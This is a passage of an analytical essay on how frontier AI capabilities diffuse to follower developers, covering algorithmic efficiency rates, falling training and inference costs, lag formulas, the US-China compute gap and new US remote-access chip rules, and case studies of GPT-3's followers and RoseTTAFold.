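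| Estimate | What it covers | a per year (range) | Years from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 (1.5 to 64) | 3.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, models at the frontier | 6 (1 to 50) | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training | 10 (2 to 50) | 1.8 |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16 | 1.5 |
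| MIRI, weighted average | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 57 | 1.1 |

The estimates disagree partly because they count different models. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, because their training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher. That makes sense for measuring how much methods have improved. But a follower doesn't have to train the teacher, so a measure of how capabilities spread should include distilled models. The estimates also cover different periods. A model trained in 2025 benefits from reasoning methods that were hardly used in 2023, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved results on some science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have.

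Evidence outside these data sets also points to several-fold savings a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about 4x a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI derives a rate of 2x to 5x a year by comparing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about as much training compute but does far worse on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

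For catch-up in recent years, a value between 10 and 25 seems most reasonable, which would bring the $100 million run down to $1 million in 1.3 to 1.8 years. The evidence doesn't rule out a rate several times lower. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still found that sources disagreed about efficiency progress by an order of magnitude.

### Do small developers gain as much?

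The formula assumes that better methods improve efficiency by the same factor for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found reasons to doubt this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, when they tried to identify the sources of the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implies for the whole period.

Researchers took a small modern language model, undid its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all those tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9 at this scale, far less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate effects, because those effects partly overlap. Including other researchers' estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, in which a model uses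 only some of its weights on each token, brought the total to about 76. That left a factor of nearly 300 unexplained.

Their explanation is that a few innovations save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. The most important is the transformer, the network design behind almost all language models since its introduction in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the earlier design, at a range of small sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the two curves to the larger runs of 2023, they estimated that an early transformer recipe would cut the compute needed by a factor of 352.

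The other innovation was correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Developers had followed a 2020 recipe that made models too large for the text they were trained on, and this mistake wasted more compute as training runs grew. Fixing it had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 by 2023. Measured logarithmically, these two changes make up 88% of the savings that Gundlach and colleagues could account for in runs of that size. Their overall rate of savings is a factor of about 2.1 a year.

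For a run of only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving from 2012 to 2023 might be no more than 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. At that rate, a small developer would gain about as much from cheaper chips as from better methods. Past rates may also overstate future savings, because developers have already switched to transformers and can't gain that saving again. Measured against LSTMs, mixture-of-experts transformers seem to improve by 63% a year simply because developers keep making the runs larger, but measured against ordinary transformers, their advantage stays constant at twofold.

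The strength of the objection depends partly on an extrapolation from tiny models. Epoch AI notes that the conclusions about large runs extend the measured curves by about five orders of magnitude. A slight error in the slope of the LSTM curve would change the factor of 352 considerably. The experiments also left out many techniques that recent developers use. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, lists some from DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, including a more compact way of storing information about earlier text and a newer procedure for adjusting the weights.

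Better data may be the largest omission. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that what is called "algorithmic progress" is mostly improvement in training data. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) reports a small experiment with model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model, and web text collections of different ages. Newer text helped more than newer designs. Gundlach's team measured how well models predict text, but another forum comment, *I don't think it helps support the idea that it's data*, replies that the benefits of good data probably show up more in the tasks people use models for. Nothing obvious prevents small developers from benefiting from cleaner text if they can get it. The effects of data could also depend on scale, but nobody has tested this properly.

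The catch-up data also suggest that the objection is too strong for recent language models. One of the models that set MIRI's trend lines, a version of EXAONE 4.0 with only 1.2 billion weights, scored at least 25 on the Artificial Analysis index, while GPT-4 scored 21.5. Savings that appear only in very large training runs can't explain such a small model's score, but close tuning to the benchmarks or training on the outputs of larger models might.

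The small developer's budget also matters. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, $1 million buys half a million GPU hours. If the developer uses its chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did, that is enough for roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about twice the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. The discouraging result at 10¹⁶ FLOP concerns a run tens of millions of times smaller. A million-dollar developer probably does gain less than a hundred-million-dollar one, but the difference should be much smaller than that between a laboratory experiment and a commercial model.

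### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known case of a strong model trained cheaply. Its final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips (Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). The final run for Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, took 30.84 million GPU-hours on the more powerful H100. At $2 an hour for both chips, DeepSeek's run would cost $5.6 million and Meta's $62 million.

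An 11-fold saving in five months would put the annual factor a above 300 if it were a trend. That rate is implausibly high, and a comparison of two models is a poor basis for estimating one. Meta's model uses all its 405 billion weights on every token, whereas DeepSeek's is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights on each token. The critic of MIRI's estimate named Llama 3.1-405B as a case where plenty of compute had made up for less efficient methods. DeepSeek therefore improved on a compute-heavy way of reaching that level, which is easier than improving on the most efficient one.

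Creating DeepSeek-V3 from scratch would also have taken more than $5.6 million, because someone had to choose the design, data and training settings before the final run. That takes experiments, many of which fail. Running 300 GPUs for a year provides 2.6 million GPU hours, almost as many as the final run used. The experiments can't all be small, either. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues add that an idea that is very valuable in a large run may look unimpressive in a small one, so a developer without much compute may discard it.

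Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies AI-driven growth, has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can afford frontier training runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can get. Both points seem right. A developer can test each idea without a hundred-million-dollar run, but it may need to spend about as much on experiments in total as on the final run.

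Developers also have to pay for data and staff. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Pilz, Heim and Brown's *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that large amounts of compute don't produce a powerful model without talented researchers. The formula therefore gives only the cost of the final training run for a developer that already knows what to do. How much of the remaining expense a follower can avoid depends on what it learns from others. Cheaper training also lets leaders do more with their money, so it doesn't necessarily help followers more.

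### The cost of running a model

Some of the saving in training is offset by higher costs of running the model. A reasoning model can match a larger one by writing a long chain of thought, and MIRI's estimate uses its score at the highest reasoning setting but leaves out the cost of the extra tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B took a tenth of its predecessor's training compute but was more expensive to use, because it wrote many more tokens per answer at about the same price per token.

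Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's tests by the lowest prices on offer between April 2024 and November 2025. They then estimated how fast the price of a fixed score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 5.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.4 to 11.5). On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it rests on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

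Prices fall for commercial reasons as well as technical ones. To separate them, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company with the hardware can offer, so competition keeps margins thin. The prices of these models fell about 4.6-fold a year. After dividing by the improvement in hardware, they attributed a factor of about 3 to better algorithms. Their calculation treats Epoch's estimate of a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar as a 30% fall in hardware cost. Correcting this would raise the factor only to about 3.5.

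Some estimates are much higher. An OpenAI post gave 40-fold a year as a reasonable estimate, and Epoch AI found yearly falls of 9-fold, 40-fold and 900-fold for three levels of capability. Most such figures track the price per token, so they don't account for the growing number of tokens per answer. The rate also depends on the level of capability. Gundlach and colleagues found a 31-fold fall a year among models with the highest scores on GPQA Diamond, but only a 1.7-fold fall among those with the lowest. New capabilities seem to get cheaper quickly at first and more slowly later.

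Meanwhile, the cost of running these benchmarks on the record-setting model of the day rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. This can happen even as prices fall. If a fixed amount of computation becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the record-setting model costs ten times more to run. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant.

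A capability can be too expensive for most users when it first appears and affordable soon afterwards. If costs fall 5-fold to 10-fold a year, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 in two to three years. Costs fell faster on the competition mathematics problems, where a model on a budget of $0.10 did about as well as a $1.00 model had done three months before.

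## Do falling costs let followers catch up, or keep the leader ahead?

Cheaper training lets a follower train a model it could not have afforded a year earlier, but it also lets the leader get a better model for the same money. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* models how capabilities spread based on these two effects. A developer invests i dollars in a training run. With the chips available at the time, that money buys b = f_h(i) operations, and with the methods available, those operations yield performance p = f_a(b). Performance is therefore f_a(f_h(i)), and both functions improve every year.

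Over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect. Every budget also buys more performance than before, which they call the performance effect.

Falling costs can let smaller developers reach the leader's current level while the leader moves past it. Suppose a capability takes a $1 billion training run today and costs fall fourfold a year, roughly the combined effect of methods improving threefold and chips 1.3-fold. A company that spends $1 billion on each model has the capability now, one that spends $100 million gets it in 1.7 years, and one that spends $1 million gets it in five years. After those five years, the company spending $1 billion can train a model that would cost $1 trillion today.

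The largest investors will also usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and other developers will reach them after delays that depend on their budgets. Governments can use the delay to prepare, and leaders can use their stronger models for defence, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. But a lead helps more against some threats than others. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

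Their basic model assumes that every actor's spending stays constant, that all actors benefit equally from better chips and methods, and that each actor has only the models it trains itself. They acknowledge that none of this is true. Leaders have raised their spending, from about $4.6 million to train GPT-3 in 2020 to reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4 by 2023. They also now keep more of their methods secret, and several design their own chips. These changes widen the gap between leaders and followers, while published or stolen weights narrow it. The model also assumes that extra performance is worth having. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a leader in that field has almost nothing left to gain and others can catch up.

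### The argument that small budgets converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that language models in general face something like this ceiling. "Meek" models are those trained on a small, fixed budget. The argument uses a scaling law for a model's error L, written here in terms of compute alone:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. The 1.7 is error that no amount of compute removes. Each tenfold increase in C removes about 30% of the rest, so each improvement is smaller than the last.

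Two developers each start with a $1,000 training run. Each year a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation, and methods become 2.8 times as efficient. The follower keeps spending $1,000, so its effective compute grows 3.9 times a year. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 a year, so its effective compute grows 14 times a year. Putting these numbers into the scaling law gives the following results.

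| Years since both spent $1,000 | Leader's spending | Difference in error | Follower's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.20 | 1.6 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

The difference in error between the leader and the follower peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks towards zero. With an older scaling law, in which error falls more slowly, it peaks after about ten years. The follower's lag in time never stops growing, but the difference in error still shrinks because the leader's later years bring so little improvement. By year 20 the leader would be spending about as much as the world economy produces in a year, so its spending has to slow down well before then.

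Like *Meek Models*, Pilz, Heim and Brown write that quickly diminishing returns would shrink a leader's advantage. The two papers disagree mostly about whether a small difference in prediction error still matters in practice.

Gundlach and colleagues give some reasons to think the two developers' models become practically equal. Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, level off as error falls, so the developers' scores converge too, although the leader keeps its advantage longer on tasks with several steps that must all succeed. They also calculate how much text an ideal judge would need to tell which model predicts it better, with a 5% chance of being wrong. The judge needs about 2.65 divided by the difference in error, or 13 tokens when the difference peaks and 30 after ten years. That increase seems a weak basis for calling the models practically equal, because 30 tokens is still only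 a sentence or two. Gundlach and colleagues concede that their argument may fail where models learn by reinforcement learning instead of imitating human text, or where models compete with each other.

### Which measure matters

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same MIT group, concludes that whether followers catch up depends on the measure used. It calls a measure meek if the gap between two developers eventually disappears even when one's compute grows exponentially faster. It proves that every measure with a maximum is meek. A measure without a maximum is meek only if it rises more slowly than log(log C), where C is compute, which is extremely slow.

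The same capability can be measured in both ways. Suppose a coding agent makes a fatal mistake at each step with probability ε. It can then complete tasks of up to about 0.69/ε steps at least half the time. That is about 69 steps for an agent with a 1% error rate and 690 for one with a 0.1% error rate. A programmer who checks the work after every step will barely notice the difference, but one who wants to hand over a whole project can give the better agent tasks ten times as long.

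A chess program running on a cheap smartphone can beat the world champion, so all serious chess programs are now equally good at beating people. A program with more compute can still beat the one on the smartphone.

Some harms become possible once AI reaches a threshold of capability. Once an AI model can reliably guide a novice through making a biological weapon, further improvement adds little to the danger, and developers with small budgets will eventually reach the threshold too. Other harms depend on how many targets an attacker can hit, or on how quickly it adapts to an active defender, and a leader's advantage in these can last. Yudkowsky's premise concerns a threshold, the ability to build AGI. Both models imply that many actors would eventually cross it, but they differ on how much the leader's further progress would be worth by then.

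The evidence for convergence is weak. Gundlach and colleagues compared the best model at any price with the best one costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, and found that the gap on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, had narrowed sharply. But that comparison concerns the price of using a model, not training one, and the gap may have narrowed partly because the exam has a maximum score. When they compared models by training budget, they had to use the number of weights as a rough stand-in for compute. That gap looked constant or growing, but they call the data inconclusive.

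The ECI has no maximum and rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so the gap in points between two developers should stay constant if the ratio of their compute does. The fairly steady gap of 7 to 8 points between open-weight and closed models fits this. But the companies behind those open-weight models have been raising their budgets, so the steady gap is weak evidence about developers whose budgets stay fixed.

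### How long a lag should a compute advantage produce?

If both developers use the same methods, the lag follows from two numbers. Let R be the leader's compute divided by the follower's, and g the factor by which the leader's effective compute grows each year. The follower is now where the leader was when the leader had 1/R of its present effective compute. The leader had 1/g^t of it t years ago, so g^t = R, and

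t = ln R / ln g

If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, g is 15. With R = 16, the lag is about 12 months.

| R | g = 4 (constant spending) | g = 15 (compute 5×, methods 3×) | g = 50 (compute 5×, methods 10×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 16 | 24 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| 100 | 40 months | 20 months | 14 months |

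The lag grows only with the logarithm of R, so when g is 15, doubling the leader's compute advantage adds only about three months. Faster progress shortens the lag, because the leader was at the follower's level more recently. If leaders stop raising their budgets, the same compute advantage will produce a lag about twice as long.

The formula gives the backward-looking lag; for the forward-looking gap, g has to be the follower's growth rate. If a follower's compute grows only threefold a year while the leader's grows fivefold, R rises from 16 to 27 in a year and the lag grows from 12 months to between 14 and 15. If the follower's compute stops growing, its lag grows by about seven months every year.

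80,000 Hours reports that researchers expect the compute gap alone to put Chinese developers about 13 months behind, close to the formula's answer for R = 16. The measured lag is about half that. When g is 15, a lag of six and a half months corresponds to an R of about 4, so Chinese developers are performing as if they had a quarter of America's compute instead of a sixteenth.

80,000 Hours attributes the difference to distillation. That may be largely right, but uncertainty in the formula's inputs could account for some of it. If methods improve tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the formula predicts a lag of under nine months from compute alone, leaving about two months to explain. Some estimates of fast catch-up include distilled models, however, so they partly count the same effect. The value of R is also uncertain, because a country's total compute is a poor guide to the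 size of its largest training run. Heim notes in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. A country with a tenth of the leader's chips can come close to the leader's largest training run by concentrating them on one model, but it will have fewer chips left for experiments and for serving users.

### Can a follower make up for a tenfold disadvantage?

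Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Anson Ho, examines whether followers can offset a gap of this size by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models. An improvement that both sides can use doesn't change R, the ratio of the leader's effective compute to the follower's. R falls only when the follower has an advantage that the leader lacks. For example, if that advantage makes the follower's compute three times as effective, R falls from 10 to 3.3.

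Inventing is the only one of the three that could put a follower ahead. Followers with little compute have a reason to look for savings, and they can take risks with a small training run that a leader might avoid with a huge one. DeepSeek, for example, devised more efficient methods for handling a model's memory of earlier text and for reinforcement learning. But Ho expects leaders to invent faster, because testing ideas takes compute and some ideas help more in larger runs. OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Leaders can also pay researchers more: junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

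Copying spares a follower some research. But a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would advance in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to do their own research. Leaders copy too, and open-weight developers make it easy for them.

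Ho thinks distillation helps followers the most. He guesses, with low confidence, that it shrinks a tenfold gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it. If that factor is three, the formula (with g = 15) gives a lag of five months instead of ten.

Writing for Epoch AI, Ho concludes that followers with a tenth of the leader's compute probably can't compete at the frontier, though he doesn't rule it out, especially if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. I think this is right, but it is compatible with a follower staying five or six months behind indefinitely, which is close enough for capabilities to spread quickly.

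He also suspects that the capability gap between America and China has stayed fairly steady because the compute gap has. The gap in training compute has grown somewhat, but training compute is an imperfect guide to overall compute budgets, on which he had too little data. He doubts that the capability gap will narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and weaker chip production hold China back. Leaders may also start using their best models to speed up their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

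### The American and Chinese compute gap

Heim put the American advantage in total compute at roughly tenfold in 2025, and 80,000 Hours puts it at roughly 16-fold in late 2026. With g = 15, the expected lag differs by only two months between these estimates. The gap in production is about 50-fold, which China narrows mainly by using American technology. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027.

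Chinese companies buy some of these chips legally. After the US restricted exports in 2022, Nvidia slightly modified its products to fall outside the limits, and DeepSeek used one of these modified chips, the H800. In January 2026 the US approved sales of the more powerful H200, but the Chinese government told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect domestic chipmakers. The companies instead bought over a million graphics cards meant for gaming and design, which fall just below the limits.

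Smuggling probably matters less. One network smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth of chips, some with their Nvidia labels replaced by those of a made-up brand. Enforcement can make a difference. After Malaysia began requiring export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

Renting is the largest route, since a developer can use chips in another country without importing them. Most of the rented capacity is in Malaysia and Singapore, though Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle and ByteDance uses a cluster in Norway. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the finished model.

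Domestic chips supply the rest, and some of these also depend on foreign factories. Heim describes how Huawei used a proxy company to obtain about 3 million chip dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in breach of the export rules. Together, these dies provide about as much computing power as a million Nvidia H100s. High-speed memory is another bottleneck. 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026 and otherwise relied on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

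A Chinese company can also use a larger number of weaker chips. Heim estimates that matching 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 Huawei Ascend 910Cs, along with more electricity and more difficult engineering. Nvidia's next generation is further ahead. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, and Nvidia's Rubin R200 at 50 quadrillion when running a model.

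### The restrictions of November 2026

Until recently, the law on renting advanced AI chips to Chinese companies was unsettled. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service. BIS now says its 2023 rule already banned such rentals to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

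A new US rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence when covered chips go to a data centre anywhere in the world that will give a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Linked data centres count as one, and the requirement can also apply to chips already installed abroad. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. The rule also covers computing used to train models that someone else then supplies to Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

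DeepSeek-V3's final training run would take about five months on 750 comparable chips, so a Chinese developer can still rent enough chips to train a model at the level of late 2024. Repeating today's largest runs would take far longer, and the limit on chips will become more restrictive as frontier training runs grow.

The effect also depends on how BIS grants licences, which it will decide case by case. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. (The title uses "SI", short for superintelligence, to mean AI.)

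Access to rented chips seems to have tightened already. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports surplus computing capacity in Asia since the change. GSMinfo, a Ukrainian technology site, relays reports in *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї* (2026) that Nvidia told partners to stop delivering servers to four Southeast Asian countries and that Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. The Moonshot report is unattributed, so I give it little weight.

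Nobody has yet measured the rule's effect on the models. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is late, but a source told Reuters (in a report carried by The Business Times) that this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective. The further delay from the rule is still a forecast. Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers, and a source said capacity within China could not make up for losing them. The company has been looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

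Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese industry, told VOA that Alibaba also relies heavily on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. He said 2027 would be critical for learning whether those systems can sustain long training runs. If the rule halved the compute available to Chinese developers, their lag would grow by about three months, according to the formula (with g = 15). The increase would appear gradually, as they release models trained after the cut. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution also expects the gap to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to domestic chips could eventually make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions.

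## What do followers learn from papers, from others' success and from the people they hire?

A developer with enough chips still has to know what to train and how. It can find out through its own experiments, which use up computing time, or learn from developers that have already done it. The developers that followed GPT-3 are unusually well documented. Ben Cottier spent about 500 hours studying them for Rethink Priorities, mostly in 2022, and interviewed or emailed about 30 experts. His study is dated, because leaders still described their methods in detail at the time and frontier training runs were far smaller, but it separates causes that are hard to tell apart in more recent cases.

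### GPT-3's followers, 2020 to 2022

Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3. Seven were "GPT-3-like", which he defined as using all of a model's weights on every token, learning by predicting the next token, and taking at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. The other two were clearly weaker. He also surveyed models announced up to September 2022 and estimated when their developers finished training them.

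| Model | Developer | Finished training | Months after GPT-3's publication | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | 7 | Better |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | about June 2021 | about 12 | Similar |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | about July 2021 | about 14 | Better |
| PaLM | Google | about November 2021 | about 18 | Better |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | January 2022 | 20 | Worse |
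| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | 20 | Similar |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 26 | Similar |

The two gaps usually quoted from the study, 7 months for Gopher and 23 for OPT-175B, end at different stages. The first ends when DeepMind finished training Gopher, which it kept private until December 2021. The second ends when Meta published OPT-175B, about four months after training it. Both start when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, which Cottier estimates could have come out four months sooner. Measured between the ends of their training runs, DeepMind was therefore at least 11 months behind OpenAI.

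For most followers, the main obstacle was the cost of compute. A typical project spent about 16 times as much on compute, including experiments and failed runs, as on salaries (90% interval 3 to 81), and far more on compute than on collecting raw text. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final run cost about $12 million, though others put it as low as $4.6 million, and that the whole project cost about $49 million. Meta spent less, $1.7 million on its final run and $6 million on its whole project, mostly because Nvidia's newer chips did much more computation per dollar. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, tried to replicate GPT-3 on GPUs donated by the cloud company CoreWeave, but it couldn't get enough of them and ended up with a model of 20 billion weights instead of 175 billion.

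Expertise was the second obstacle, though money could partly replace it. According to Cottier, only the best three to seven laboratories in the world could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with $2 million for compute. A team of four with $10 million might have managed it if they had two years' combined experience training models with at least a billion weights, because they could have afforded more failed attempts and less efficient code.

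Google had the chips, engineers and data, but still took about 18 months to produce a model like GPT-3. It seems not to have realised how useful such a model would be. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to reach GPT-3's scale before OpenAI, but that doing so might not have been a priority. DeepMind was quicker because it had already begun to scale up its language models, but GPT-3 still "did add an organizational push" there, according to Geoffrey Irving, who worked on DeepMind's Gopher model.

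Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the biggest help to followers, ahead of donated compute and free software for large training runs. His best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with an interval of 1 to 18 months. Excitement grew most when people began posting what they had done with OpenAI's API, some time after the paper came out. So a developer that sells access to a model can speed up its rivals even if it keeps the weights and methods secret.

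The free software came largely from Nvidia, whose Megatron-LM splits a training run across thousands of GPUs. Nvidia sells the GPUs, so it gains when more people can train large models. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all used Megatron-LM.

Technical details in papers helped less. Every developer in the case studies published its hyperparameters, settings such as how fast the weights change during training. Copying them saves perhaps 8% of the compute needed for a replica (interval 1% to 20%). OpenAI didn't publish GPT-3's training code, and Cottier guesses that this delayed EleutherAI by two months but Meta by only two weeks. If that is roughly right, withholding code mostly slows weaker followers, because a company with good engineers can soon write its own.

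Followers also helped each other. EleutherAI compiled the Pile, a large text dataset, and released it for free, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade, in which each dataset, tool or smaller model that someone releases makes the next large model easier to build, even when the original leader releases nothing more.

Until May 2022, developers built their own GPT-3-like models through incremental research. They changed something, usually the size, the language or the training recipe, because a new result brings more attention than an exact copy. This produced nine models, and none of their owners made the weights widely available. OPT-175B and BLOOM were then released more widely. Perhaps 1,000 researchers were eligible to apply for OPT-175B alone, and from then on more people got a copy through open publication than had ever built such a model. There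 were still few builders, and Cottier was 85% confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model up to then came from an AI company with more than $10 million or a partnership that included one.

He found no leaks or thefts, and he doubts that any follower had come up with the same idea independently. Independent discovery is harder to rule out, because a laboratory that comes second by a few weeks may change its project and never mention it.

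OPT-175B is the weakest case in the study. It came within about 2% of GPT-3 on 14 benchmarks, but people who used both complained that it was much worse in practice, and Cottier later conceded that he probably shouldn't have counted it as a successful replication. If it doesn't count, the first model of GPT-3's quality that outsiders could obtain may have been GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University in August 2022, which would make the wait 26 months instead of 23.

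### Why it helps to know that something works

A rival's announcement that an idea worked can persuade a developer to fund it, even if the announcement gives no technical detail. Suppose a project costs $12 million and would be worth $60 million if it worked. At a 10% chance of success, it loses $6 million on average, so a sensible manager turns it down. If the announcement raises the manager's estimate to 50%, the expected gain is $18 million. Researchers whose first three attempts fail also have more reason to try a fourth, because they know someone else has succeeded.

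Epoch AI calls these "four minute mile" effects, after the barrier that the runner Roger Bannister broke in May 1954. John Landy beat Bannister's time 46 days later. But Landy had been trying to run a four-minute mile for well over a year, so Bannister's success can't fully explain his. AI developers that follow a breakthrough within months may also have been working toward it already.

In one scientific case, the follower recorded what it had known about the leader's work. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 easily won the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind gave a short talk about the program on 1 December and promised a paper. David Baker's group at the University of Washington came second. Minkyung Baek, a member of the group, said she felt she had lost her job, but the talk also gave her ideas to try.

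Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list five things they learned from DeepMind's presentation:

- AlphaFold 2 starts from the sequences of related proteins themselves, not from statistics computed from them.
- It uses attention, the mechanism at the heart of transformers, to connect distant parts of the sequence.
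- It passes information back and forth between the sequence and a map of distances within the protein.
- It then adjusts the positions of the atoms directly in three dimensions.
- Training corrects the whole network at once, working back from the errors in the final structure.

The talk didn't explain how to connect these parts, so Baker's group tried many arrangements. A network that handled the sequence and the distance map in parallel did much better than the group's previous program, and adding a third track for the three-dimensional coordinates did better still. This design differs from AlphaFold 2's, which works on the coordinates only after it has finished with the sequence and distance map. The group's GPUs also lacked the memory to train on large proteins whole, so it trained on pieces. It found that combining predictions from several pieces was more accurate than predicting the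 whole protein at once.

The group released the program, RoseTTAFold, in June 2021 and published it in *Science* on 15 July, the same day DeepMind's paper appeared. UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* announced that the researchers had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance. Baek and colleagues write more cautiously that RoseTTAFold was still not as good as AlphaFold 2. Part of the difference may be due to hardware. DeepMind reported using several GPUs for days on one prediction, while RoseTTAFold took about ten minutes on one GPU to predict the basic shape of a smaller protein. So a university group needed only a talk and about seven months of work to get most of the way to DeepMind's performance. But it was the second-best group in the world at this problem, and a newcomer would surely have needed longer.

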